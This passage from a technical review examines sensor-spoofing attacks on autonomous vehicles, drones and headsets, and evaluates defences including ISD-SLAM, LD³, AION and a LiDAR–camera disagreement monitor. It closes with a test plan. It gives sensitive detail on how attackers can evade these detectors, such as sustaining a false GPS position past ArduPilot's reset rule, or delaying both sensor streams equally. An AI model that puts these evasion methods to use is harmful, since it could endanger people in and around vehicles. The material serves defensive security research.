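Excluding a spoofed sensor stops the error from growing but does not remove the error already in the fused estimate. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) points out that detection takes time, so the estimate already contains part of the error when the software isolates the sensor. If a spoofed LiDAR adds a false sideways speed of 1 m/s and the alarm comes after 0.3 seconds, the estimated position is already 0.3 m off.

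The software can remove the attack's effect on the current estimate by storing recent estimates and inertial readings, going back to an estimate from before the attack, and recalculating the movement since then without the LiDAR. It can rarely determine exactly when the attack began, so it has to go back further than necessary, and the whole recalculated period counts as dead reckoning.

### ISD-SLAM

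ISD-SLAM is a defence that covers every step from alarm to recovery. SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) means building a map while working out the vehicle's position in it. Nagata and colleagues designed ISD-SLAM in *D-SLAMSpoof* to counter their own attack, in which a single roadside laser device falsifies part of a passing vehicle's LiDAR scans.

In simulation, the attack pushed the position estimate at least 3 m off in 87.2% of trials, averaged over three LiDAR SLAM programs, compared with 22.8% for an older attack. On indoor recordings made with real equipment, the new attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Two of the three programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already fuse the LiDAR with an IMU, so adding an unspoofed inertial sensor was not enough to protect them.

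ISD-SLAM keeps the inertial estimate separate and compares the SLAM output with it. Its detection score is

D = w₁·E_heading + w₂·E_speed

where E_heading measures how far the two estimates differ in direction, E_speed measures how far they differ in speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The software raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

The paper defines E_heading as the normalized inner product of the two direction vectors. It equals 1 when the directions agree and falls as they separate, so the software presumably uses something like one minus the product. Even then, a 5° error changes the term by only 0.004, although at 20 m/s it moves the estimate 1.7 m sideways every second. The software would therefore have to detect a small false heading through the speed term, which is possible only if that term compares the directions of the velocities as well as their magnitudes.

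Nagata and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold with 300 rounds of automatic optimization on one course, then kept them fixed on two others. On both of those, the precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.96 and the recall (the share of attacks detected) was 0.97. The paper reports this as an accuracy above 90%. They also acknowledge that good weights are hard to choose for a route the designers do not know in advance.

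After an alarm, ISD-SLAM discards the SLAM output and switches to dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM, which clears the accumulated error. The restarted program knows only how far the vehicle has moved since the restart, so the software joins the old and new trajectories by combining three movements:

current pose = pose at detection × movement from detection to restart × movement since restart

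Here a pose is a position and orientation, and the multiplication applies one movement after another. Any error in the first two terms stays in every later position. The pose at detection may include drift from before the alarm. For the movement between detection and restart, ISD-SLAM assumes the vehicle kept a constant velocity. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 1 m/s² for five seconds, it covers 37.5 m, but the constant-velocity model gives 50 m. The dead-reckoning estimate that the system used during the attack would be a better choice for this movement.

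The paper doesn't explain how the software recognizes that an attack has ended, which is a serious gap.

The paper shows the remaining position error only as a graph, with no number that could be compared with the width of a lane. After the attack begins, the error rises sharply without the defence and much less with it. Nagata and colleagues also tested the defence only in simulation, against attacks on FAST-LIO2. Their experiment with real equipment tested only the attack.

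The design assumes one spoofing device and accurate inertial data. If a coordinated attack also used sound to falsify the IMU's readings, switching to dead reckoning would make the system rely entirely on false data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a chain from an IMU attack to a collision that requires the inertial sensor to dominate the fusion, and switching to dead reckoning creates that condition.

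### How long dead reckoning is safe

*D-SLAMSpoof* cites position errors of 0.29 m on ordinary roads and 0.74 m on highways as enough to take a car out of its lane. *Drift with Devil* (2020), a study of satellite spoofing, calculates nearly the same limits as half the difference between lane width and car width. Its figures correspond to a car 2.11 m wide in a lane of 2.7 m or 3.6 m. Both limits assume the car starts in the centre of the lane.

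An accelerometer with a constant bias b produces a position error of

e = ½bt²

after t seconds. With a sideways bias of 0.02 m/s², the error reaches 0.29 m after 5.4 seconds and 0.74 m after 8.6 seconds.

These times are optimistic for a car that was just under attack. If its estimated sideways speed is also wrong by 0.05 m/s when dead reckoning begins, the times fall to 3.4 and 6.5 seconds. A tilt error of 0.12° would have the same effect as the bias.

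*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (Zhang and Jiao, 2026) provides a rough check on the formula. In its simulation, a drone that navigates by camera and IMU lost its camera. The position error was about 0.08 m after four seconds and 0.25 to 0.30 m after seven, which matches a bias of about 0.01 m/s². At that bias, the lane limits would allow 7.6 and 12.2 seconds. But the simulated IMU had no bias at start-up, so a real one could do worse.

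### What wheel odometry adds

Wheel sensors measure forward speed directly, so the computer no longer has to integrate acceleration to get it. If the software also assumes that a car does not slide sideways, the sideways error comes mainly from the heading. A gyroscope bias g turns the estimated heading steadily, and on a straight road at speed v the sideways error is about

e = ½vgt²

with g in radians per second. The table shows how long the error takes to reach each lane limit, starting from a correct heading.

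| Dead reckoning with | Ordinary road, 10 m/s, limit 0.29 m | Highway, 30 m/s, limit 0.74 m |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer bias of 0.02 m/s², perfect gyroscope | 5.4 s | 8.6 s |
| Wheel sensors, gyroscope bias of 200° per hour | 7.7 s | 7.1 s |
| Wheel sensors, gyroscope bias of 50° per hour | 15 s | 14 s |
| Wheel sensors, gyroscope bias of 0.5° per hour | 155 s | 143 s |

The accelerometer times in the first row are optimistic, because a gyroscope bias of 200° per hour would also tilt the estimate and could cut them to 4.2 and 6.1 seconds. The last row is also optimistic, because random noise and errors in the wheel measurements matter more over two minutes.

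*Wheel-GINS* (2025) lists the values of 200° and 0.5° per hour for a low-cost chip and a much better unit, respectively. The paper also measured the position drift of a car averaging 6 m/s while researchers withheld its satellite positions. With the low-cost chip on the car's body and a calibrated wheel speed, the largest horizontal error averaged 0.71 m in outages of 30 seconds, 1.91 m in outages of 60 seconds and 4.46 m in outages of 120 seconds. If the 0.71 m were entirely sideways, it would correspond to a remaining gyroscope bias of about 54° per hour, close to the third row. Mounting the chip on the wheel reduced the 120-second error to 2.23 m, because the rotation cancels part of the bias.

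With wheel sensors, even a cheap IMU can keep a slow car's position estimate accurate to within about a metre for half a minute. That doesn't justify driving that way for 30 seconds at highway speed, because at 30 m/s the same heading error makes the car drift sideways five times as fast.

*OdoNet* (2021) tested how much of the improvement comes from measuring speed. In 60-second outages, a system that relied on motion constraints such as the no-sliding assumption drifted by about 12 m with one of two IMUs. Adding a wheel sensor cut the drift by about 74%, and using a neural network to estimate speed from the IMU cut it by about 68%. A spoofed IMU would also mislead the network.

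Wheel sensors also need calibration, since tyre pressure and load change a wheel's effective radius. In *Mobile Robot Localization* (2024), a robot travelled about 70 m in 130 seconds on wheel and inertial data alone. Its final position error was 0.35 m when the software had estimated the wheel radii and sensor bias beforehand, and 5.3 m without those estimates. The estimates rely on the robot's other position sources, so a slow attack can distort them before the alarm goes off, as with the gyroscope correction discussed earlier. Wheel sensors fail when the tyres slip, for instance on ice.

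### Stopping in the lane

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, treat stopping as part of the defence. Their system, LD³, compares the car's estimated position with the lane lines in its camera image, adds up the differences and stops the car in its lane when the total crosses a threshold. They considered having the car drive on or pull over, but both require a position estimate that the car no longer has. Stopping also limits how long the attack can continue.

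LD³ brakes at 4 m/s². The average speeds in two of its test recordings were 10.9 m/s on a local road and 26.3 m/s on a highway, which give stopping times of 2.7 and 6.6 seconds. With an accelerometer bias of 0.02 m/s², dead reckoning would drift by 0.07 m and 0.43 m over those times, staying within the lane limits with 2.7 and 2.0 seconds to spare. With the false sideways speed of 0.05 m/s assumed above, the highway time limit falls to 6.5 seconds, slightly less than the stopping time. Dead reckoning alone is therefore just about adequate for an immediate stop, but not for much driving beforehand.

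While the car brakes, Shen and colleagues fuse the suspect position estimate with the camera's lane measurement instead of relying on dead reckoning. They give less weight to whichever source puts the car farther from the lane centre. If one source's distances have been four times as large as the other's over a recent window, its covariance is four times as large. If their current distances are 0.8 m and 0.2 m in the same direction, weighting each by the inverse of its covariance gives 0.32 m, whereas a plain average gives 0.5 m.

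This rule sets trust weights by assuming that an attacker wants to report a large deviation, without determining which sensor is right. It can therefore penalize an unspoofed sensor that correctly measures a car far from the centre, so an early alarm is important.

The team tested LD³ on 562 traces of a satellite-spoofing attack, created from real driving recordings. The system detected every attack, raised no false alarms and always stopped the car before it straddled the lane line. It also worked on a full-size test vehicle. The evaluation excluded roads without lane markings, and the team assumed that nobody attacks the position estimate and the lane detector simultaneously. Coordinated spoofing of the camera and the LiDAR would violate this assumption.

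Stopping needlessly can be dangerous. *Seeing is Deceiving* describes a test of Autoware in which a phantom made the vehicle halt so abruptly that a following car would probably have hit it. Shen and colleagues argue that a stop in the lane should not normally cause a collision if the following driver keeps a safe distance, but that is less reassuring for an emergency stop.

When the alarm concerns an object instead of the car's position, the car may have time to check before braking hard. At 10 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 m. If the LiDAR reports a pedestrian 30 m ahead and the camera does not, the car has 1.75 seconds, or 17 LiDAR scans, to gather evidence before it must brake. At 15 m/s it has about a tenth of a second, and at 20 m/s it is too close to stop at 4 m/s². Slowing down at the first sign of disagreement gives the car more time to check and does little harm if the object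 is a phantom.

A car that stops within range of a roadside spoofer may also keep receiving false data. Zhang and Jiao simulated a similar problem for a drone, using camera outages rather than attacks. Some outages ended after eight seconds and others only when the drone left a dark zone, and the drone could not tell which kind it faced when the camera failed. When it hovered and waited, it completed 93 of 96 flights with the first kind of outage and none of 96 with the second.

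Zhang and Jiao's recovery software brakes and then backs up by about half a metre. If the camera recovers, the software treats the outage as dependent on position and crosses the zone at the next attempt. With a map, the software completed 93 of 96 flights with the first kind of outage and 85 of 96 with the second. A car on a public road usually can't reverse, so it would have to creep forward, which requires reliable obstacle detection.

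### When to trust a sensor again

Most rules for readmitting a rejected sensor are designed to handle faults. ArduPilot, open-source software for drones and small vehicles, uses a Kalman filter that compares satellite positions with predictions from the IMU. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter rejects a position that differs too much from its prediction, but if the difference persists for about seven seconds, it resets its estimate to the satellite position. This makes sense for a fault, since after seven seconds the inertial estimate may be less accurate than the satellite reading. However, an attacker can get a false position accepted just by sustaining it for that long.

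PX4, another open-source autopilot, also resets to the satellite position in its default mode. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* describes an experimental alternative that prevents such resets if another source of position or speed is available. The filter uses the satellite signal again only when tests indicate that it can be trusted. The vehicle may then move jerkily if the estimate has drifted.

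Some rules use only the quality of a sensor's data. The mine robot built by Hu and colleagues relies less on its camera once its air-clarity score falls to 0.4, and in the recorded run it resumed normal use at 0.66. A gap between the limits for reducing and resuming use of a sensor is useful because a system with a single limit can switch back and forth when the score hovers around it. But a spoofed image can be clear, so this score cannot show that the image is genuine.

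The software therefore also has to compare the returning sensor with sensors that it never excluded. This becomes harder the longer the vehicle has been on dead reckoning. With an accelerometer bias of 0.02 m/s², the position estimate may be a metre off after ten seconds, so the software has to accept positions at least that far away, including false ones. The speed estimate will have drifted by only 0.2 m/s, so comparing movement over several seconds is a stricter test than comparing positions. However, it misses a false position that moves exactly as the vehicle does, so a careful system would run both tests.

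Zhang and Jiao's software declares the camera usable only after it has recovered and delivered three further accepted updates. If the estimated position jumps by more than 0.30 m within half a second while the drone keeps flying, the drone brakes and lets the estimate settle. The recovery attempt ends if the drone is blind for more than 12 seconds. If the camera comes back briefly and fails again, the 12-second count does not restart.

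In one study of a drone that temporarily lost its camera data, what happened when the camera recovered mattered more than differences in drift during the outage. When the drone stopped or went back to a place its camera had already seen, 2% to 8% of the accumulated error remained. When it flew on and the camera recovered in front of unfamiliar surfaces, the median error was 16.5 cm with one flight controller and 6.1 cm with another. A vehicle returning from dead reckoning would similarly benefit from recognizing a place it mapped before the attack, provided the stored map contains no false data.

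### Provoking the alarm

An attacker can also trigger any response in the table. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reports tests on a military-style autonomous vehicle with hidden malicious code in its LiDAR. Cutting off the LiDAR data triggered the vehicle's fail-safe, an emergency stop that looked just like an ordinary fault. The fail-safe avoided a crash but let the attacker stop the vehicle at will. Phantom obstacles made the vehicle swerve and abandon its mission.

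An attacker can also provoke a switch to prepare a second attack on the remaining sensors, as in the earlier object-detection examples of jamming the LiDAR or dazzling the camera. If the vehicle is running on inertial data alone, a sound source near the IMU may be enough to steer the position estimate.

Position errors from repeated alarms can also add up. Suppose each switch and restart leaves an error of 0.3 m where the trajectories join. After ten switches the total error is about 0.95 m if the directions are random, and 3 m if the attacker can make them all the same. A car that can find its position on a trusted map corrects the error after each restart, but a system that uses odometry alone does not.

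Raising the alarm threshold makes alarms harder to provoke but lets more attacks go undetected. ArduPilot's documentation describes the same trade-off for faults. The autopilot's fail-safe normally stops the vehicle when two of three consistency scores stay above a threshold for a second. A low threshold can stop the vehicle unnecessarily on rough ground or in hard turns, while a high one lets it travel further off course before stopping.

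Designers can instead make the first response mild and escalate only if the disagreement continues. Slowing down is a good first response because the sideways error of wheel-based dead reckoning grows more slowly at lower speeds. With a gyroscope bias of 50° per hour, the error takes 14 seconds to reach the 0.74 m limit at 30 m/s, and 25 seconds at 10 m/s. The car can also stop in 2.5 seconds from 10 m/s, compared with 7.5 seconds from 30 m/s. An attacker can still provoke the slowdown, but a false alarm then delays the vehicle instead of leaving it stationary on a highway.

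## Judging a detector from its tests

To set an alarm threshold, a designer needs to know how many attacks the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises. Nobody appears to have published those figures for a system that reweights camera, LiDAR and inertial data while an attacker falsifies those sensors together. Manufacturers may have run such tests privately.

In an April 2026 survey, Khan and colleagues described attacks that exploit the fusion process itself as relatively under-explored. Most of the sensor defences listed in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, protect only one type of sensor. One of them, CPD-MhIMU, uses adaptive fusion against spoofing, but it fuses several different inertial sensors and does not use a camera or LiDAR.

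Trust weights have been tested against deliberate deception in one other setting. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy*, Hallyburton (2025) simulated a smart city in which many agents share what they detect and a fusion step gives less weight to less trusted agents. Several honest agents may observe the same street corner and outvote a dishonest one, which three sensors on one car often cannot do. For a single vehicle, the dissertation proposes a different design that combines neural networks with logical rules, but reports only feasibility studies of it.

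The tests closest to coordinated spoofing each cover part of the problem: real data with false timestamps, falsified LiDAR data with an unspoofed camera, and a falsified position with an unspoofed IMU.

### Genuine data at the wrong time

Fusion software usually matches LiDAR scans to camera images by comparing their timestamps. A standard component of ROS 2, a widely used framework for connecting robot software, accepts a pair if the timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance, without checking the contents of the image or the scan.

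*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents DejaVu, an attack on this step. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network but does not alter any image or scan. In one version, a malicious device takes over as the network's master clock and repeatedly sets the time back by 0.2 seconds. In another, a program records LiDAR scans and republishes them with fresh timestamps just before the genuine scans arrive, so the software pairs a current image with an old scan.

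Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame cut the car-detection score of MVXNet, a camera–LiDAR detector, from 84.1 to 9.7 on KITTI, a fall of 88.5%. The scores for pedestrians and cyclists fell by 61% and 55%. Delaying the camera alone had almost no effect.

The scoring rule probably accounts for much of the fall for cars. KITTI normally counts a car as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. A 4 m long car approaching at 10 m/s moves 1 m in the 0.1 s between scans, so a box one scan out of date overlaps the true position by only 60%. The detector may therefore have found the car but placed it where it was one scan earlier.

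Longer delays are dangerous. In a simulation with Autoware, old LiDAR scans made the vehicle fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the vehicle braked for a car that had already passed. The team did not try the attack on a real vehicle.

AION is the same group's answer to DejaVu. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, start from the fact that a camera and a LiDAR observe the same scene, so their data should match best when both come from the same moment. A small network turns the features of each image and each scan into a list of 256 numbers. During training, it learns to give an image and a scan from the same moment similar lists, and to give those from different moments dissimilar ones. The penalty for similarity between frames i and j carries the weight

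λ = tanh(|i − j| / τ)

where τ sets how fast the weight rises with distance in time. If τ is 3, for example, frames one step apart get a weight of 0.32 and frames five steps apart get 0.93. The network can therefore treat neighbouring frames as nearly alike, which they are.

On the road, AION compares three recent images with three recent LiDAR scans, giving a three-by-three grid of similarities. In normal driving, the highest values lie on the diagonal, where image and scan come from the same moment. An algorithm called dynamic time warping finds the path through the grid with the highest total similarity. If the LiDAR lags, the best matches move off the diagonal, the total falls and the anomaly score rises. The check takes about 3.3 milliseconds per frame.

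The team tested seven timing patterns on KITTI and nuScenes, including frozen frames, random replacements, gradual drift and frames in reverse order. They report AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked sample a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AION averaged 0.949 for timing attacks on the camera alone, 0.950 for those on the LiDAR alone, and 0.920 for "most" attacks on both.

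The 0.920 average excludes two of the seven joint attacks, and including them lowers it to 0.75. The table separates the attacks. It also shows the share of attacked windows (groups of three image–scan pairs) that AION detected when its threshold was set to give false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean windows. Each cell lists the KITTI result first and the nuScenes result second.

| Streams shifted in time | AUROC | Attacked windows detected |
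|---|---|---|
| Camera only, average of seven attacks | 0.946, 0.953 | 44%, 36% |
| LiDAR only, average of seven attacks | 0.946, 0.953 | 49%, 36% |
| Both, by different amounts, average of five attacks | 0.907, 0.932 | 37%, 35% |
| Both, in the same reversed order | 0.522, 0.510 | 100%, 1% |
| Both, frozen on the same frame | 0.127, 0.098 | 6%, 0.3% |

For the five joint attacks that AION handles well, the team deliberately gave the camera and the LiDAR different delays, so the two streams did not match. In the last two rows, which are the only coordinated attacks in the test, the false streams match and AION fails.

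The 100% detection rate for reversed KITTI data must be a mistake or an artefact. A detector that found every attack with a false alarm rate under 1% would have an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the same paper reports 0.522.

An AUROC near 0.1 is worse than guessing, because the detector usually rates frozen data as more normal than real driving. The printed algorithm probably explains this, since it adds up similarities along the path, which can cover up to five cells of a three-by-three grid. In normal driving, only the three diagonal cells are close to 1. When both sensors repeat one frame, every cell can be close to 1, so the total rises towards 5 and the data appear unusually well aligned.

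Treating an unusually high total as suspicious wouldn't solve the problem, because a car waiting at a red light on an empty street produces the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding inertial data or signals from the car's internal network, but leave this for future work. The wheel-speed signal from the internal network looks more useful than inertial data, because an IMU would expose a frozen scene only when the car turned or changed speed.

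The gap matters because delaying the camera and LiDAR by the same amount can be very harmful. When DejaVu delayed both streams by one frame, the car score of BEVFusion, a detector common in industry software, fell from 88.8 to 9.6. Delaying only the LiDAR cut the score to 30.5.

The DejaVu paper includes an earlier detector that learns normal similarity grids and flags any that differ. It scored 0.968 on KITTI and 0.985 on nuScenes against a "constant" joint attack. The paper attributes these scores to degraded similarity between the sensors, so the attack probably did not freeze the two streams identically, and the results probably do not contradict AION's failure.

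AION's tests also include no fabricated images or scans. A phantom pedestrian adds a few dozen points to a current scan and leaves its timing correct, and a list of 256 numbers that summarizes the entire scene would probably change very little.

### A monitor for sensors that disagree

*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from much the same team as the frustum attack, proposes a defence against fabricated LiDAR data. It assumes that a Trojan, malicious code or circuitry hidden in a component, has compromised the LiDAR. The Trojan can rewrite distances in the LiDAR's data packets but has no access to the camera or the driving computer, so the camera data can be trusted.

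Their monitor works on tracks, which are objects that the software follows from frame to frame. Tracking software commonly keeps a score for each track,

L = ln (P_real / P_false)

where P_real is the probability that the object exists and P_false the probability that it is a false alarm. A matching measurement raises L. If a sensor reports nothing, L changes by ln(1 − P_D), where P_D is the chance that the sensor would have detected a real object.

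Suppose the LiDAR reports a smoothly moving phantom that adds 4 to the score L in each frame, while the camera, which detects 90% of real objects, reports nothing and subtracts 2.3. L then rises by 1.7 per frame and reaches 8.5 after five frames. At that point the software assigns a 99.98% probability that the phantom is real, even though the camera never detected it.

The monitor adds up a separate score for each sensor. In this example, the LiDAR's score is 20 after five frames and the camera's is −11.5. The software rejects any track for which the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold, so it would reject this one if the threshold were below 31.5. If an attacker falsified both sensors, their scores would rise together and the gap would stay near zero.

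A frustum attack also keeps the gap small, because the false points line up with a real car in the image. The team therefore built a second design, track-to-track fusion, which tracks objects separately for each sensor and checks whether the tracks agree in three dimensions. For the camera tracks, a network estimates each object's distance from the image alone.

The team tested the designs on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which the attack made the software detect danger that did not exist, judged by a standard rule for safe distances. Each cell lists the KITTI figure first.

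| Attack on the LiDAR | LiDAR alone | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | 97%, 100% | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Old scans replayed in order | 33%, 31% | 44%, 31% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 2% |
| Old scans replayed in reverse | 36%, 32% | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Frustum attack | 65%, 67% | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |

Both designs clearly help, and track-to-track fusion helps most. Its result against the frustum attack is the best published evidence that a camera's own distance estimate can expose false LiDAR points that fit the image. The paper's introduction slightly overstates the results in the table by putting safety-critical incidents below 5% for every attack, when the rates for the replay attacks on KITTI reached 8% and 14%.

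The safety score counts only false danger, so it leaves out the more dangerous mistake, which is failing to notice a real car. When the Trojan removed a real object from the LiDAR data, nearly every design scored as safe, and Hallyburton and colleagues say this is a limit of the score.

Their tracking figures also show that the monitor makes object-removal attacks more damaging. On KITTI, removing an object caused ordinary fusion to miss only an extra 0.06 tracks per frame on average, because the camera still detected the object. The figure rose to 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with track-to-track fusion. Both designs treat any disagreement between sensors as a sign that the object is fake, so an attacker can delete a car by hiding it from one sensor. Under this attack, the monitor removed most of the benefit of having a camera.

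The paper gives no figure for how often the monitor rejects real objects in ordinary driving, such as a pedestrian the camera misses at night. The attack settings were also fixed in advance, with little tuning. An attacker who knew the rejection threshold might do better.

### Slow drift in a reported position

The remaining test concerns ego-motion and uses a virtual-reality headset instead of a car. Some headsets save power by sending their camera and inertial data to a nearby server, which runs visual-inertial odometry and returns the position and orientation of the wearer's head. Between replies, the headset uses its own IMU to update the last position and orientation it received.

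Saha, Absur and Debroy (2025), in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry*, assume that an attacker controls the server and falsifies some of its replies, but that the headset's own inertial data are trustworthy. For each reply, their software measures how far the reported pose lies from the poses the headset has calculated since it last accepted a reply. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, processes these differences and IMU statistics. The team trained it on 100 clean runs, so it reconstructs unusual motion poorly, and the software treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack.

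The headset discards a suspicious reply and continues on inertial data. After 12 strongly suspicious replies in a row, it accepts the next one anyway, so that its drift does not grow without limit.

When half of the replies were false, the defence cut the average position error from 13.0 cm to 1.4 cm and the average orientation error from 34° to 2°. With 75% false, it cut the orientation error from 49° to 23°, but the position error rose from 14.3 cm to 27.8 cm. Saha and colleagues attribute this rise to the forced acceptances, which repeatedly reset the headset to a false pose. An attacker could try to cause this by sending only false replies, much as a persistent false satellite position gets past the seven-second rule in ArduPilot.

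The detector classified more than 95% of clean replies as normal, but under attack it rejected far more of the genuine replies. When 25% of replies were false, it classified only 44% of all replies as normal, so even if it caught every false reply, it also rejected about 41% of the genuine ones. The team attributes this to false replies corrupting the poses that the software uses to check the next reply.

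The attack was not subtle, despite the word "slow" in the title. It caused an average orientation error of 16° with only a quarter of the replies falsified. The false replies were mixed at random with genuine ones, which leaves jumps that a steady drift would not. The team emulated the headset on a desktop computer and replayed recorded sensor data. They reported the best of ten runs for each condition, so typical results are probably worse.

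### The closest tests side by side

The table adds four tests from earlier sections. None of the seven tests combines falsified camera and LiDAR data that agree with each other, an attacker who adapts to the defence, and a measured false-alarm rate.

| Test | What the attacker falsifies | What the defence trusts | Where | Adaptive attacker? | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AION | Timing of camera, LiDAR or both | Contents of the data | Recorded data; a small network of computers replaying them | No | Below 1% of windows, by choice of threshold |
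| Sensor-disagreement monitor | LiDAR | Camera | Recorded data | No | Not reported |
| Saha and colleagues | Pose returned by a server | Headset's IMU | Emulated headset, recorded data | No | Up to 5% of replies |
| ISD-SLAM, in *D-SLAMSpoof* | LiDAR | Inertial and wheel sensors | Simulation | No | Not given per frame; 4% of alarms were false |
| Xu, Deng and Zhang's visual-odometry detector | Reported position and objects | Camera | Simulation; a small robot for printed patches | No | Not reported |
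| VG-SAF | Nothing; software damages camera, LiDAR or both | Each sensor's estimate of its own errors | Simulation | No | Not applicable; no alarm for attacks |
| Khan and Hasan's phantom | Camera and LiDAR, in agreement | Not applicable; no defence | Altered recordings | No | Not applicable |

Every defence that was tested against spoofing relies on something the attacker did not falsify. This is a reasonable way to begin, but the detection rates do not apply to an attacker who also falsifies the trusted part. VG-SAF is the only one of the seven that adjusts trust weights continuously, and nobody tested it against an attack.

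### From a rate per frame to alarms per hour

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a detector that checks every frame. At 10 frames a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the detector raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average.

The remedy is again to require several alarms in a row. Requiring three would cut the false alarm rate to 0.036 an hour if false alarms in successive frames were independent.

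The remedy also causes real attacks to be missed. On nuScenes, AION detected about 36% of attacked windows, and the test attacks lasted ten frames. If each of ten windows independently had a 36% chance of detection, an attack would trigger at least one alarm 99% of the time, but three in a row only 24% of the time. Real windows are not independent, and the paper does not report how many whole attacks AION detects.

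Fog also breaks the assumption for false alarms. It lasts for minutes, so a false alarm in one frame makes another likely in the next. Suppose the per-frame rate is still 1% overall, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. False alarms then arrive in about 36 bursts an hour, averaging ten frames each, and 81% of the bursts last at least three frames. The vehicle gets 29 false alarms an hour instead of 0.036, roughly 800 times as many.

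Requiring more alarms in a row does not help much when the cause of false alarms lasts ten minutes. A detector needs a separate way to recognize conditions that make its readings unreliable, and test reports should give a false-alarm rate for each condition. If a car gets 0.036 false alarms an hour in clear weather and 29 in fog, and it spends 2% of its time in fog, the average is 0.6 an hour, nearly all of it from fog.

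Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the share of test frames under attack. If half of the test frames were under attack, ISD-SLAM's precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.97 imply false alarms on about 4% of clean frames. On a road where one frame in a thousand was under attack, only about 2% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Saha and colleagues' headset discards up to 5% of good replies, which raised its position error in clean runs from 0.07 to 0.4 cm, but a car that stopped in its lane at that rate would be undrivable.

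Low false alarm rates also take a lot of driving to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms in a test lasting T hours, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. Confirming a rate of 0.036 per hour therefore takes 83 hours without a false alarm. The whole of nuScenes, 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, lasts 5.6 hours, so raising no false alarms on it would show only that the rate is below about one every two hours.

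### A test plan

A convincing test of adaptive fusion would start with four versions of the same vehicle software, with either fixed or adaptive weights and with or without an alarm. All four should have the same sensors, networks and training data. The version with fixed weights and no alarm is the baseline, and comparing the other three with it would help separate any benefit of the adaptive weights from any benefit of the alarm.

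An attacker can spoof any one of the three sensors, any two, or all three, which gives seven combinations. Testers should run the four combinations with more than one sensor in two versions, one in which the false readings agree and one in which they do not. That makes 11 attack conditions, plus clean driving. Comparing the two versions shows how much coordination helps the attacker.

The tests should cover every attack in the earlier table, plus replayed data. Each attack also needs a similar natural event as a control.

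| Attack | Natural event to test beside it | Driving outcome to record |
|---|---|---|
| A projected sign or object, camera only | Posters and signs on passing trucks | Needless braking |
| A pattern that changes stereo distance | A scratched or dirty lens | Late or needless braking |
| Sound at the inertial sensor | A rough road; gyroscope bias | Leaving the lane |
| LiDAR points that fit the camera image | Reflections from glass and wet roads | Needless braking; hitting the displaced car |
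| One object that fools camera and LiDAR | Ordinary debris on the road | Hitting the object |
| Objects that hide a car from camera, LiDAR and radar | A parked car partly behind a sign | Hitting the car |
| Sound at a camera's stabilizer | Blur from potholes | Losing or confusing a tracked person |
| A phantom in camera and LiDAR | A real pedestrian standing still | Needless braking; failing to brake for the real pedestrian |
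| False motion in camera, LiDAR and IMU | A gentle bend; a bus filling the view | Leaving the lane |
| Old data with new timestamps, in one stream or both | Network delay; waiting at a red light | Hitting a vehicle; braking for one that has gone |

Testers should report each attack result alongside results from attack-free runs in fog, in darkness, in a smooth tunnel and with half a degree of calibration drift. These conditions make sensors disagree or stop returning useful data even when nobody is spoofing them. Testers should also set all thresholds on separate recordings before they run any attack, and report every run instead of only the best one.

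Testers should assume that the adaptive attacker knows the weights, the thresholds and the response to an alarm. Against AION, such an attacker would delay both streams equally. Against the sensor-disagreement monitor, the obvious attack is to falsify the camera as well, or to hide a real car from the LiDAR. Testers should report the greatest harm the attacker can cause without an alarm, such as the sideways error after ten seconds compared with the lane limits of 0.29 m and 0.74 m. They should also vary the size of the false signal and include medium-sized errors.

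Some attackers also have physical limits. One version of the test should limit the attacker to what lasers, projectors and loudspeakers can do, for instance 200 false LiDAR points per scan. Another should let the attacker rewrite the data inside the vehicle, which is the easiest way to test all three sensors together.

Detection scores alone would distort the result. Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm to the whole vehicle, because later stages may filter the error out. An attack can also endanger the vehicle while barely changing a component's score. When DejaVu delayed camera and LiDAR equally by five frames, a common car-tracking score fell by only 1.4%, although at 10 frames a second a car doing 20 m/s travels 10 m during that delay. The test should therefore count collisions, lane departures and needless stops.

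Recorded data cannot supply those counts, since the recording does not change when the car brakes. The trials need a simulator in which the vehicle's actions affect what its sensors receive next. Testers can then repeat the most harmful cases with real spoofing equipment, first against sensors on a fixed stand and then against a car moving on a closed track. On the track, the attacker also has to aim at moving sensors and keep the false signals synchronized.
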